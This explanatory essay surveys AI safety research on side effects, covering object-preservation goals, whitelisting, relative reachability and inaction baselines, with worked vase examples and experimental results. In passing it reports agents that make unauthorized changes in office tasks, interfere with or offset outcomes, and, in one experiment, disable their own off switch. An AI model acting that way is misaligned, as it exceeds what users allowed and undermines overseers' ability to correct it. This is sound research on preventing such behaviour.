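# Reachability and reversibility as substitutes for goals about preserving objects

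## The vase problem and the terms needed to discuss it

In research on the safety of artificial agents, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require. The standard example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Its designer rewards it for reaching the far side quickly and gives no thought to the vase. Going around the vase takes a little longer than going straight ahead and breaking it, so a robot that maximizes its reward breaks the vase.

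In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a version in which the robot moves a box across the room and knocks over a vase of water. The robot can do this without malfunctioning. They argued that a reward covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, and that an agent pursuing it may accept a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

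Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, reserves the term "side effect" for disruptions that the objective does not need, and contrasts breaking the vase, which the robot could have gone around, with breaking eggs, which a cooking robot has to do to make an omelette.

One remedy is to tell the robot to preserve the vase. This is an object-preservation goal, which is a goal or penalty that refers to particular things and requires them to remain intact. Somebody then has to decide whether a vase that has been broken and glued back together, or replaced with another, counts as the same vase. Most research on side effects has instead tried penalizing change in general, without referring to specific objects such as vases.

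### Why designers want a general penalty

A designer can easily discourage a robot from breaking a single vase by subtracting reward if it does. Amodei and colleagues were worried about the other damage the robot could do, such as shorting an electrical socket or damaging a wall, because the designer would have to foresee each case. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) treats this as a version of the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. According to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), designers usually patch the reward by hand, a bit at a time, to discourage behaviour they dislike.

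*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) imagines a software agent that is ordered to bring disk use below 90 percent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. The paper proposes an early form of explicit prohibition, a constraint called "dont-disturb". The designer writes a logical sentence, for example that every file either has a copy on tape or still exists, and the planning program may not take any action that makes the sentence false. The constraint overrides direct orders, so the agent must refuse if deleting files without backup is the only way to free the space. Anything the designer forgets to include stays unprotected, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls the explicit listing of such constraints "labor-intensive and brittle". Whitelisting also requires the designer to write a list, but of permitted changes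 instead of forbidden ones.

Amodei and colleagues gave two further reasons for a general approach. Side effects are similar across very different jobs (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so a solution for one job might carry over to others. They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, because a room may already be the way people want it, with the vase where somebody put it.

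Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that a strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette, whatever the reward for cooking it. Instead, they give the agent its task reward minus β times a penalty at each step, where β is a weight that the designer sets. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette. The penalty alone does not distinguish the vase from the eggs, so the agent has to weigh it against the reward. A penalty of this kind, for how much the agent changes the world or what can be done in it, is called an impact measure.

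Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP that a value-agnostic impact measure, meaning one computed without any information about what people care about, probably cannot be useful in the way designers want. She mentioned an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, though she was not sure how much she liked it, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill matters if the water is special in some way, even though the robot's movements are the same in both cases.

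Language-model agents now produce side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of eleven models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and tickets. In 15.2 percent of all runs, and 12.8 percent of those that met the user's goal, the model changed something the user had not authorized, for instance by commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer's email. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, since the benchmark counts any change the model makes before it asks for clarification. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorized change. Getting these figures required specifying, for each task, which changes the user permitted. It is hard to imagine doing the same for a robot that moves freely around a house.

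### States, actions and policies

Work on impact measures uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring it reward. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as "robot at the door, vase intact". An action is something the agent can do in that state. The action leads to a next state, with chance sometimes affecting which one, and this step is called a transition. A policy is a rule that gives the action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and the reward function determines that number.

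The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, and later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one step later and as 8.1 if it arrives two steps later.

Impact measures also need an action that amounts to doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues assume a special "noop" action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The noop helps define the baseline, which is the state an impact measure compares with the present one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that researchers on side effects often choose the outcome in which the agent takes no action as the baseline. In a toy world, the designer can add a noop to the list of actions. A physical robot has no obvious equivalent, and Amodei and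 colleagues observe that suddenly ceasing to act may not be passive at all for a robot carrying a heavy box.

The designer also chooses the state encoding, which determines which differences between situations count as different states. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows states to be anything from raw sensor readings to symbolic descriptions of the objects in a room, and calls such choices "more art than science". It does require states to have the Markov property, which means that a state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. This still leaves the designer a lot of freedom, and the choice of encoding affects what a penalty on change counts as a change. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is a constant feature of the room under one representation and constantly changing under another.

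### Identity and restoration

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "the same". Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, and qualitative identity means being exactly alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) gives the example of a pan that is cold at one time and hot at another. It is one pan throughout, but it is no longer exactly as it was. Conversely, two new mugs from one box may be exactly alike, but they are still two mugs. If a guest drops one and the host brings out the other, the guest has a different mug that is exactly like the first. In the case of the vase, the original is the particular object that stood in the room at the start, and a duplicate is another object exactly like it.

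An earlier state is restorable if some policy could bring it back, and restored once it has come back. If someone leaves a kitchen drawer open, its closed state is restorable because one push would close it, but it is restored only when somebody gives that push, which may not happen. Some changes leave the earlier state unrestorable. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) separates the actions of software agents into those that the agent can correct later, such as moving a calendar event, and those that nobody can take back. It classes sending an email as irrevocable because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message.

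People discussing side effects easily confuse "restorable" with "restored". When the AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that people can fix vases, Krakovna replied that fixing takes time, which makes the intact vase less reachable than if the robot had gone around it. This reply addresses how restorable the vase is, but not whether the robot will ever fix it.

Published tests and proposals differ on which of the two they require. In a small grid world from Leike and colleagues, an agent must push a box out of its way to reach a goal. A score hidden from the agent drops by 10 points if the box ends up in a corner and by 5 if it ends up against a continuous wall. There is no extra penalty for leaving the box where the agent could push it back, even if it never does. Weld and Etzioni's "restore" constraint, which they defined alongside "dont-disturb", requires the agent to clean up by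 the end of the plan, for example by hanging up phones and closing drawers, unless the goal itself rules that out.

### The vase example and its two encodings

A small constructed example brings these distinctions together. A room holds the original vase, a broken vase, or a duplicate in the original's place. The robot has three actions. "Wait" is the noop. "Break" breaks an intact vase, whether original or duplicate. "Replace" swaps a broken vase for a duplicate. An action that does not fit the situation, such as replacing an intact vase, changes nothing, and no outcome depends on chance. The robot cannot repair a vase, so once the original is broken, no action leads back to it. The example leaves out the robot's position and its reward for crossing the room because neither affects what can happen to the vase.

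The three-state encoding gives each of these situations its own state. The two-state encoding records only whether a vase is present or broken, so it gives the original and the duplicate the same label.

| Situation in the room | Label in the two-state encoding | After "wait" | After "break" | After "replace" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vase | Vase present | Original | Broken | Original |
| Broken vase | Vase broken | Broken | Broken | Duplicate |
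| Duplicate vase | Vase present | Duplicate | Broken | Duplicate |

The two-state encoding leaves out a real difference, but it is adequate by the standards of reinforcement learning. From "vase present", waiting or replacing the vase leads to "vase present", and breaking it leads to "vase broken", whichever vase is on the table. The vase's history doesn't affect any later label, so the Markov property gives the designer no reason to record it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* describes a parallel in logic. In a language that cannot distinguish people with equal incomes, "has the same income as" behaves exactly as "is identical with" would. The two-state encoding likewise cannot distinguish one vase from another, and nothing within the encoding shows that this distinction is missing.

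### The proposed substitution

The idea to be tested is that an impact measure could replace the goal of preserving objects. The two main candidates are relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be from the baseline, and attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes it for changing how well it could do on a set of auxiliary reward functions. These functions only measure what the agent could still achieve and do not set its task. If the robot breaks the vase, it can no longer reach states in which the vase is intact, or do things it might later have to do, such as putting flowers in the vase, an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. The robot therefore has a reason to go around the vase. Neither calculation needs a term for the vase or any other object, so the designer seems never to have to decide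 whether it is the same vase.

This could go wrong in two ways. The robot might break something, keep the ability to undo the damage, and never use it. Or it might replace the broken object with a duplicate that the measure can't distinguish from the original. The second outcome matters if the original had irreplaceable value, meaning value that no duplicate would have, as a vase might for someone who inherited it from her grandmother.

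## Goals that name the objects to be preserved

A designer could turn an object-preservation goal into a penalty by giving the robot a list of objects at the start. At every later moment, the robot loses a point for each listed object unless something in the world is both the same object and intact. Counting the points is easy, but somebody has to write the robot's tests for "same" and "intact".

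An object can pass one test and fail the other. A cup that loses its handle, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is ordinarily still the same cup, but it is no longer intact. A duplicate cup is intact, but it is not the cup on the list. The test for "same" also has to cover harder cases:

- A vase breaks and somebody glues the pieces together. Is it the vase that broke?
- Workers replace the planks of a ship one at a time until none of the old ones is left. Is it still the same ship?
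- An amoeba divides in two. Which of the two, if either, is the original?
- A potter kneads two lumps of clay into one. Has either lump survived?
- Somebody takes a clock apart and later reassembles it from the same parts. Is it the same clock, and did it exist in the meantime?

### The ship of Theseus

The ship of Theseus is the best-known of these cases. In Plutarch's account, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Constitution*, people gradually replaced every part of the ship, and philosophers in Athens debated whether it was still the same ship. Thomas Hobbes, in *Elements of Philosophy* (1655), imagined a man who kept the old planks as they came out and put them back together in the same order. This leaves two ships, one with an unbroken history going back to Theseus and one with all the original planks. Each has a good claim to be the original, but two different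 ships can't both be it.

The penalty goes wrong if the designer's test counts both the repaired ship and the one rebuilt from its old planks as the ship of Theseus. The robot could then burn either one without losing a point, because the other would still count. If the test counts neither, it implies that ordinary maintenance destroyed the ship.

Three simple answers to the puzzle are that an object stays the same if it has the same matter arranged as before, if it has the same form (its shape and organization), or if it has a continuous history as that kind of thing. Applied strictly, they give different results:

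| What happens | Same matter | Same form | Continuous history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers replace every plank of a ship, one at a time | Different ship | Same ship | Same ship |
| Somebody builds a ship from the old planks | Same ship | Same ship | Different ship |
| Somebody glues all the pieces of a broken vase together | Same vase | Same vase | Different vase |
| A duplicate vase takes the place of the original | Different vase | Same vase | Different vase |

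Each answer causes trouble for a robot. If matter is what counts, the robot might refuse to replace a ship's rotten planks. Hobbes accepted that a ship with some new planks is only partly the same ship, so a robot using his test would lose a little of the ship with each replacement. If continuous history is what counts, the robot has no reason to glue the broken vase, because the vase ceased to exist when it broke. If only form counts, any duplicate counts as the original. Adriaenssen and Alma (2021), in *Thomas Hobbes and Thomas White on Identity and Discontinuous Existence*, doubt that anyone has ever believed that being of the same kind is enough for being the same individual.

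Hobbes himself struggled to settle on an answer. Adriaenssen and Alma describe an earlier manuscript in which he argued against Thomas White, who held that nothing can come back into existence once it has gone. Hobbes wrote there that a ship ceases to exist when it loses a part it needs for sailing, and that fitting a new part makes a different ship. A crew that removed the rudder and fitted another a few moments later would therefore have a new ship, although replacing the rudder bit by bit might preserve the old one. Yet Hobbes also wrote that dismantling a ship and rebuilding it with the same planks and nails produces the same ship. Adriaenssen and Alma argue that these two claims conflict, because only the first makes continuity necessary.

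Division and merging are harder still. John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding*, held that "one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence, nor two things one beginning". This rule implies that the two amoebae can't both be the original, and that the potter's new lump can't be both of the old ones, but it gives no way to choose between them. Some philosophers avoid the conflict between the ships by saying that there is more than one kind of sameness. On their view, the repaired ship is the same ship as the original, and the rebuilt one is the same collection of planks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this does not help with the amoebae, since each has an equal claim to be the same amoeba as the original.

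Hobbes and Locke both concluded that whether a changed object is still the same object depends on what kind of thing it is. For Hobbes, a river is the same river as long as it flows from the same source, whatever water is in it. Locke observed that a mass of matter becomes a different mass if it loses one atom, but an oak can lose branches and still be the same oak. This seems to me a sensible account of how people talk, but a designer who used it would need a separate test for each kind of object.

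One object may need two tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that squashing a clay statue destroys the statue but not the lump of clay it is made of, although the two are in the same place. An instruction to preserve "that thing on the shelf" does not specify which one the robot should keep. Some philosophers consider disputes about such cases merely verbal, but a designer who agrees still has to choose a test, because the robot cannot compute the penalty without one.

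### How whitelisting works

TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), proposed a penalty that refers to objects without requiring a list of the ones to protect. TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, who later developed AUP. His method, whitelisting, works as follows:

1. The agent divides its knowledge of the world into separate objects.
2. For each object, it keeps a probability for every class the object might belong to, such as 0.5 for "chair", 0.3 for "phone" and 0.2 for "computer".
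3. The designer shows the agent examples of acceptable changes, for instance on video, and the agent records which classes of object turn into which others. These changes form the whitelist.
4. When the agent acts, it compares its new probabilities with its old ones. It loses reward in proportion to the probability that has moved between classes, except where the whitelist permits the move.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to "vase" and 0.1 to "shards" for the object on the table. After knocking the object over, it assigns 0.95 to "shards". A probability of 0.85 has moved from "vase" to "shards", and the robot receives a penalty proportional to that amount unless the whitelist includes the change.

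Each entry in the whitelist permits a change in only one direction, so allowing an agent to turn shards into a vase doesn't also allow it to do the reverse. In a comment on the post, Krakovna called this very important because it lets a measure treat causing irreversible damage differently from preventing it. Gaps in a whitelist are also less dangerous than gaps in a list of prohibitions, because if the designer forgets to include a harmless change, the agent only misses an opportunity.

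TurnTrout regarded classes as a rough approximation and sketched a finer version, in which the agent represents each object as a point in a space learned from data. Similar objects should lie close together in this space. The whitelist stores the start and end points of permitted changes. If an object moves from z₁ to z₂, the agent compares this with each permitted change from a to b by adding the distance between z₁ and a to the distance between z₂ and b. The smallest total determines how unfamiliar the change is, and so how heavily to penalize it.

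### The gridworld test

TurnTrout tested the class-based version in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of at most five by five squares. He compared an agent using whitelisting with an ordinary Q-learning agent, which learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action. Both received reward for reaching a goal square quickly, and neither had an explicit penalty for breaking objects. To imitate imperfect vision, he drew the agent's confidence in each object's true class from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and varied the standard deviation from 0 to 0.175.

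At reasonable levels of noise, the whitelisting agent completed every level without a side effect, while the ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. As more noise made the whitelisting agent less certain what it was looking at, it failed up to 10 of the 100 levels but still broke almost nothing. The ordinary agent never failed a level.

The result supports the idea that a penalty on class changes can protect vases that the task reward ignores. It provides little evidence about sameness, because the worlds were already divided into objects of known kinds. TurnTrout acknowledged in the comments on the post that he had made the problem easier by assuming a convenient way of dividing up the world.

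### Exchanging one vase for another

TurnTrout describes the agent as assigning probabilities to the possible "identities" of each object, but these identities are classes such as "vase" and "chair", so they do not distinguish one vase from another. If the robot swaps the original vase for a duplicate, there is a vase on the table both before and after the swap.

The system's object tracker decides which object at one moment corresponds to which object at the next. The robot receives no penalty for the exchange under any of three kinds of tracker. A tracker that relies on position treats whatever stands on the table as a single continuing object, whose class has not changed. A tracker that relies on appearance also matches the duplicate to the original. A better tracker follows each vase along its path and detects that the original has gone into a cupboard and another vase has come out. The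 agent then has the information that the vases are different individuals, but the penalty does not use it, because both objects have remained vases throughout.

Tracking makes more difference in the constructed example, where the robot breaks the original vase before replacing it. If the robot is certain of every class, each complete change of class carries a one-point penalty, and the whitelist is empty, then the robot loses a point for "break". With a tracker that relies on position, it loses another point for "replace", because the object on the table changes from a broken vase to an intact one. With a tracker that follows paths, "replace" carries no penalty, because the pieces remain pieces and the duplicate was always a vase. With either tracker, the robot receives no penalty for leaving a vase on the table that is not the original. With the position-based tracker, the penalty for "replace"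 even discourages the robot from replacing the vase, until the designer adds the change from "broken vase" to "vase" to the whitelist.

The finer version of whitelisting would detect if a vase were swapped for a visibly different one, since the two would lie at different points in the learned space. An exact duplicate would lie at the same point as the original, so the agent would have no change to penalize, even if the original had irreplaceable value.

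### Where the object descriptions fail

TurnTrout listed object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist out of view, as one of the problems. An agent has to distinguish an object that has left its camera's view from one that has ceased to exist. Otherwise, the robot could set a vase rolling towards the edge of a table, look away, then look back and take the heap of shards for a new object. It would receive no penalty because it never saw the vase break. Better tracking could solve much of this problem.

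Very slow damage could escape the penalty for a different reason. The agent reduces the penalty when a shift in its probabilities might be noise, and damage spread over a long enough period could look like noise at every step. TurnTrout thought that an agent that did not need to correct for noise would not have this problem.

The example of the tiled floor raises a deeper problem, which is that a whitelist can stop protecting an object when the agent changes how it represents the world. Suppose the whitelist does not permit the agent to turn a floor into loose tiles. If the agent later learns more and comes to represent the floor as many separate tiles, it no longer counts pulling one up as a side effect, because the tile remains a tile. As with the statue and the clay, removing tiles can destroy the floor while leaving every tile intact. TurnTrout had assumed that the agent would not need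 to identify objects on several levels at once, such as a forest, a tree and its bark. He thought it would be hard to prove that a whitelist keeps its meaning when the agent changes how it divides up the world, even if one could find the right translation between the old description and the new.

If the robot passes a powerful magnet over a hard drive, it can erase the data, but whitelisting applies no penalty because the drive is still classed as a hard drive. It is plausibly still the same drive, too, by the tests of matter, form and continuous history. The test for "intact" fails here because the owner wanted to keep the information, and TurnTrout did not see how to represent that sensibly even in the finer version.

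Whitelisting can also make an agent interfere with other people, a problem TurnTrout called clinginess. If the robot is penalized whenever a vase becomes shards, it has a reason to stop the owner from smashing her own vase, or to put the vase where nobody can touch it. One remedy is to measure changes against a baseline in which the robot does nothing. TurnTrout doubted this would be enough, because people also react to what the robot does, and the robot would still be penalized for their reactions. An object-preservation goal has the same problem if it counts a broken vase as a failure no matter who broke it.

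TurnTrout also considered penalizing irreversible effects, and thought the reachability penalty from Krakovna and colleagues was a step in the right direction. The penalty would fail in the real world if applied literally, even with unlimited computing power, because entropy may prevent the universe from returning to exactly the same configuration. Krakovna and colleagues had not suggested applying it literally. A practical version has to ignore some differences between the earlier and later states, so it depends on how the designer chooses to encode states.

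TurnTrout, who later questioned whether impact is mainly about changes in the state of the world, asked whether people care about reversibility or "just outcomes for the objects involved". The two can differ. If the robot breaks the original vase and puts a duplicate on the table, the two-state encoding records the change as reversed, but the original vase is still broken.

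## Relative reachability: penalizing states that can no longer be reached

Relative reachability builds on a simpler quantity, which measures how easily an agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor, and E is the expected value, meaning the average over random outcomes. An agent that is already in y needs no steps, so the reachability is 1. If γ is 0.99 and the best route takes three steps, the reachability is 0.99³, or about 0.97. If no policy leads to y, N is infinite and the reachability is 0.

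A state is less reachable when the robot might never get there, as well as when the state is far away. Suppose the robot's best policy has an even chance of getting to y in two steps and otherwise never gets there. The reachability of y is then half of 0.99², or about 0.49.

The agent can calculate this by working backwards from y, without trying every policy. The reachability of y from itself is 1. From any other state, it is γ times the average reachability of y from the next state, under the action that makes that average highest.

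Setting γ to 1 gives undiscounted reachability, which is the highest probability of ever getting to y. In a deterministic environment, this is 1 if there is any route to y and 0 otherwise. An undiscounted penalty is therefore zero for any change the agent could reverse, while a discounted one also depends on how long reversing it would take.

### One broken vase or a hundred

The most direct reachability penalty is 1 − R(current state; baseline), which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability. Earlier work on safe exploration, which tries to prevent agents from doing damage while they learn, used a similar idea to keep the starting state reachable.

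Unreachability hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. If the robot breaks a vase that nobody can repair, it can't get back to the baseline, so the penalty is 1, and it stays at 1 even if the robot breaks another ninety-nine. Krakovna describes this as a "what the hell effect". It is worst when the task itself requires something irreversible, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, because the agent then has no reason to be careful about anything else. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* points out that an agent rewarded only for reversibility would lose the same amount of reward for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire.

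In the box environment from Leike and colleagues, a small example of the problem, the agent can push a box but not pull it. The shortest path to the goal pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent could push it back. But pushing it back would leave the agent on the other side of the box, so the agent and the box can't both return to their starting squares. Unreachability is therefore 1 on either path, and the agent takes the shorter one.

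### Comparing every state

Relative reachability considers all the states the agent might want to reach, and not only the baseline:

d(current; baseline) = (1/|S|) × the sum, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

S is the set of states and |S| is the number of states. For each state s, the agent subtracts how reachable s is now from how reachable it would be from the baseline. If the result is negative, because s has become easier to reach, the agent replaces it with 0, so gains for some states cannot make up for losses for others. The agent then averages the results over all states.

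Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a room containing two vases, which has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With undiscounted reachability, breaking the first vase cuts off the two states in which it is intact, so the penalty is 2/4. Breaking both cuts off three of the four states, for a penalty of 3/4. In the box environment, pushing the box into the corner cuts off more states than pushing it to the right, so the agent has a reason to take the longer path.

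The measure penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but the difference is smaller than one might hope. If the states record only which vases are intact, each broken vase halves the number of reachable states. The first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25, and the tenth less than 0.001. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first therefore adds slightly more to the penalty than breaking all the others combined.

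The sum runs over states and doesn't refer to vases or any other objects, but the designer must supply the states. The definition gives every state equal weight, whether or not anyone desires it, although *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes relative reachability as protecting access to "desirable states". Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could add a weight for each state, perhaps learned from human feedback. The measure would then no longer be value-agnostic.

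### The vase example

In the constructed example from the first section, the baseline is the untouched room with the original vase on the table, and γ is 0.99. Breaking the vase and replacing it take one step each, and nothing brings the original back.

Each "loss" in the table is a state's reachability from the untouched room minus its reachability from the current room, or 0 if the difference is negative.

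| State s | R from untouched room | R after breaking | Loss | R after replacing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Two-state encoding* | | | | | |
| Vase present | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase broken | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| *Three-state encoding* | | | | | |
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Broken | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Duplicate | 0.9801 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging the losses gives the penalties:

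- In the two-state encoding, breaking the vase costs (0.01 + 0)/2 = 0.005, which is (1 − γ)/2.
- In the two-state encoding, the penalty after replacement is (0 + 0)/2 = 0.
- In the three-state encoding, breaking the vase costs (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3.
- In the three-state encoding, the penalty after replacement is still (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

The room and the robot's abilities are the same in both encodings, yet the penalty for breaking the vase is about 67 times as large in one as in the other. If the designer sets the weight β to 100, the robot loses 33 points per step for a broken vase in the three-state encoding and half a point per step in the two-state encoding. A shortcut worth a few points could easily outweigh the half-point penalty. With undiscounted reachability, the two-state penalty would be 0, because the robot could always put a duplicate on the table.

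With the same formula, the designer's choice of encoding alone determines whether replacing a broken vase with a duplicate removes the penalty. In the two-state encoding it does, even though the original is still in pieces. In the three-state encoding the penalty for the original remains, as someone who cared about that particular vase would want. But that penalty is the same whether the robot replaces the vase or leaves the pieces on the table, so it gives the robot no reason to put out a duplicate for an owner who would be glad of one.

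### Why counting options is not enough

Relative reachability resembles an older quantity called empowerment, which Salge, Glackin and Polani describe in *Empowerment* (2013) as a way to measure how well an agent has kept its options open. Their example is a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no wine to open. Formally, empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions could carry to its own sensors at a later time. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that, in a world without chance or noise, this equals the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can bring about.

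Krakovna and colleagues argue that penalizing the robot for losing empowerment would miss some side effects. If one state becomes unreachable and another becomes reachable, the number of options may stay the same, as in their example of an agent that swaps the sushi on a conveyor belt for a vase.

The three-state vase example shows how this can happen. In one step, the robot can reach two states from the untouched room (original or broken), two from the room with the broken vase (broken or duplicate), and two from the room with the duplicate (duplicate or broken). Its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, in all three situations, so a penalty on lost empowerment would be 0 even when the original can't be recovered. In two steps, the robot can reach three states from the untouched room but only two from either of the others, so the penalty would be positive. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*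 (2019) criticizes empowerment for this dependence on an arbitrary choice of horizon.

Relative reachability avoids this problem because it compares the states one at a time. An agent cannot offset losing access to the original by gaining access to the duplicate if the encoding distinguishes them.

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a related result: an assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment may choose an interface that gives them a lot of influence over things irrelevant to any of their goals, rather than one that lets them achieve every goal they might have.

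### Three baselines

In the vase example, nothing changes unless the robot acts, so it is obvious what the untouched room looks like. In most rooms, things change even when the robot does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues consider three baselines, and two conveyor belt examples show how they differ.

One baseline is the **starting state**, with which the agent compares the present state. In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a person eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square elsewhere. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any state where the dish is full, so relative reachability with this baseline penalizes the agent for the person's action. The agent can avoid the penalty by pushing the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call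 interference.

**Inaction.** The agent compares the present state with the state that would exist now if it had done nothing since the beginning. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken by now. From that imagined state, the broken vase has a reachability of 1. From the actual state, the agent would need several steps to break the vase, so discounted reachability is lower and the agent is penalized for having saved it. The agent therefore does best by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

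Under **stepwise inaction**, the agent compares the present state with the state that would exist if it had done nothing instead of its *last* action. It is penalized only once for saving the vase, at the step when it collects the reward, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back.

The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and when it does break, it would have broken whether or not the agent took its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues therefore have the agent simulate two futures in which it does nothing more, one starting from the present state and one from the baseline. For each state s, the method averages the reachability of s along each future, giving later steps less weight, and penalizes the difference between the two averages. The vase breaks in only one of the futures, so the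 agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

This correction doesn't handle every case. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent has no reason to close it. Running the inaction baseline from the beginning solves this, because in that baseline the agent never opens the door and the vase stays intact. The paper recommends that baseline for this reason.

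Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are formally very similar. In both cases, the agent undoes the effect of something it did earlier, so the world ends up as it would have been without the agent. People want the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back, and neither inaction baseline distinguishes between them. Researchers have not settled on one baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) chose stepwise inaction because it penalizes the agent only once for each action and does not penalize doing nothing.

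Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. Letting go of the controls at any moment would cause a crash, so spilling coffee in the car would not count as a side effect by comparison.

### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

In a 2019 revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability against unreachability with all three baselines, along with the attainable utility measure that AUP uses. They used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less over time and not at all in the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

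A score of 1 meant the behaviour the designers wanted, and 0 meant the unwanted behaviour they were testing for. An agent with no penalty scored 0 in the box environment, 0.98 with the vase on the belt and 0.8 with the sushi. The two belt environments mainly test whether a penalty makes a well-behaved agent worse.

The table gives the outcomes for unreachability and for relative reachability as defined above, which penalizes only losses.

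| Measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Left alone | Saved | Stuck in the corner |
| Unreachability | Inaction | Left alone | Put back to break, unless undiscounted | Stuck in the corner |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Left alone | Saved | Stuck in the corner |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Pushed off the belt | Saved | Pushed to the right |
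| Relative reachability | Inaction | Left alone | Put back to break, unless undiscounted | Pushed to the right |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Left alone | Saved | Pushed to the right |

The agent with the unreachability penalty left the sushi alone even with the starting-state baseline, but *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the results, says this was "arguably, for the wrong reason". The agent could never return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always 1 and did not affect its choices. In both the sushi and box tests, the attainable utility measure produced the same behavior as relative reachability.

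Undiscounted relative reachability avoided offsetting because the agent could reverse taking the vase off the belt, so it had no penalty to offset. This result depends on penalizing only decreases in reachability. When Krakovna and colleagues also penalized increases, the agent put the vase back on the belt even without discounting. But penalizing increases helped in another environment, where the agent could disable its own off switch. Under the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered only decreases, but not when it covered both.

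These results support the design of relative reachability, but the agents had two advantages. For each penalty and environment, Krakovna and colleagues chose whichever of eight β values between 0.1 and 300 gave the best score. That score reflected the designers' true preferences, which the agent could not observe and a real-world designer could not simply look up. The agent also had a perfect simulator for predicting what would happen if it did nothing.

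The exact calculation also takes too much computation for anything much larger than a grid world, because it requires working out how reachable every state is from every other. The 2020 follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, rewarded the agent for being able to complete future tasks, which produces the same incentives as relative reachability when the environment has no randomness. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, an agent without this reward caused two side effects per episode, and an agent using the exact calculation caused none. With three of each, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to approximate it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for the agent without the reward.

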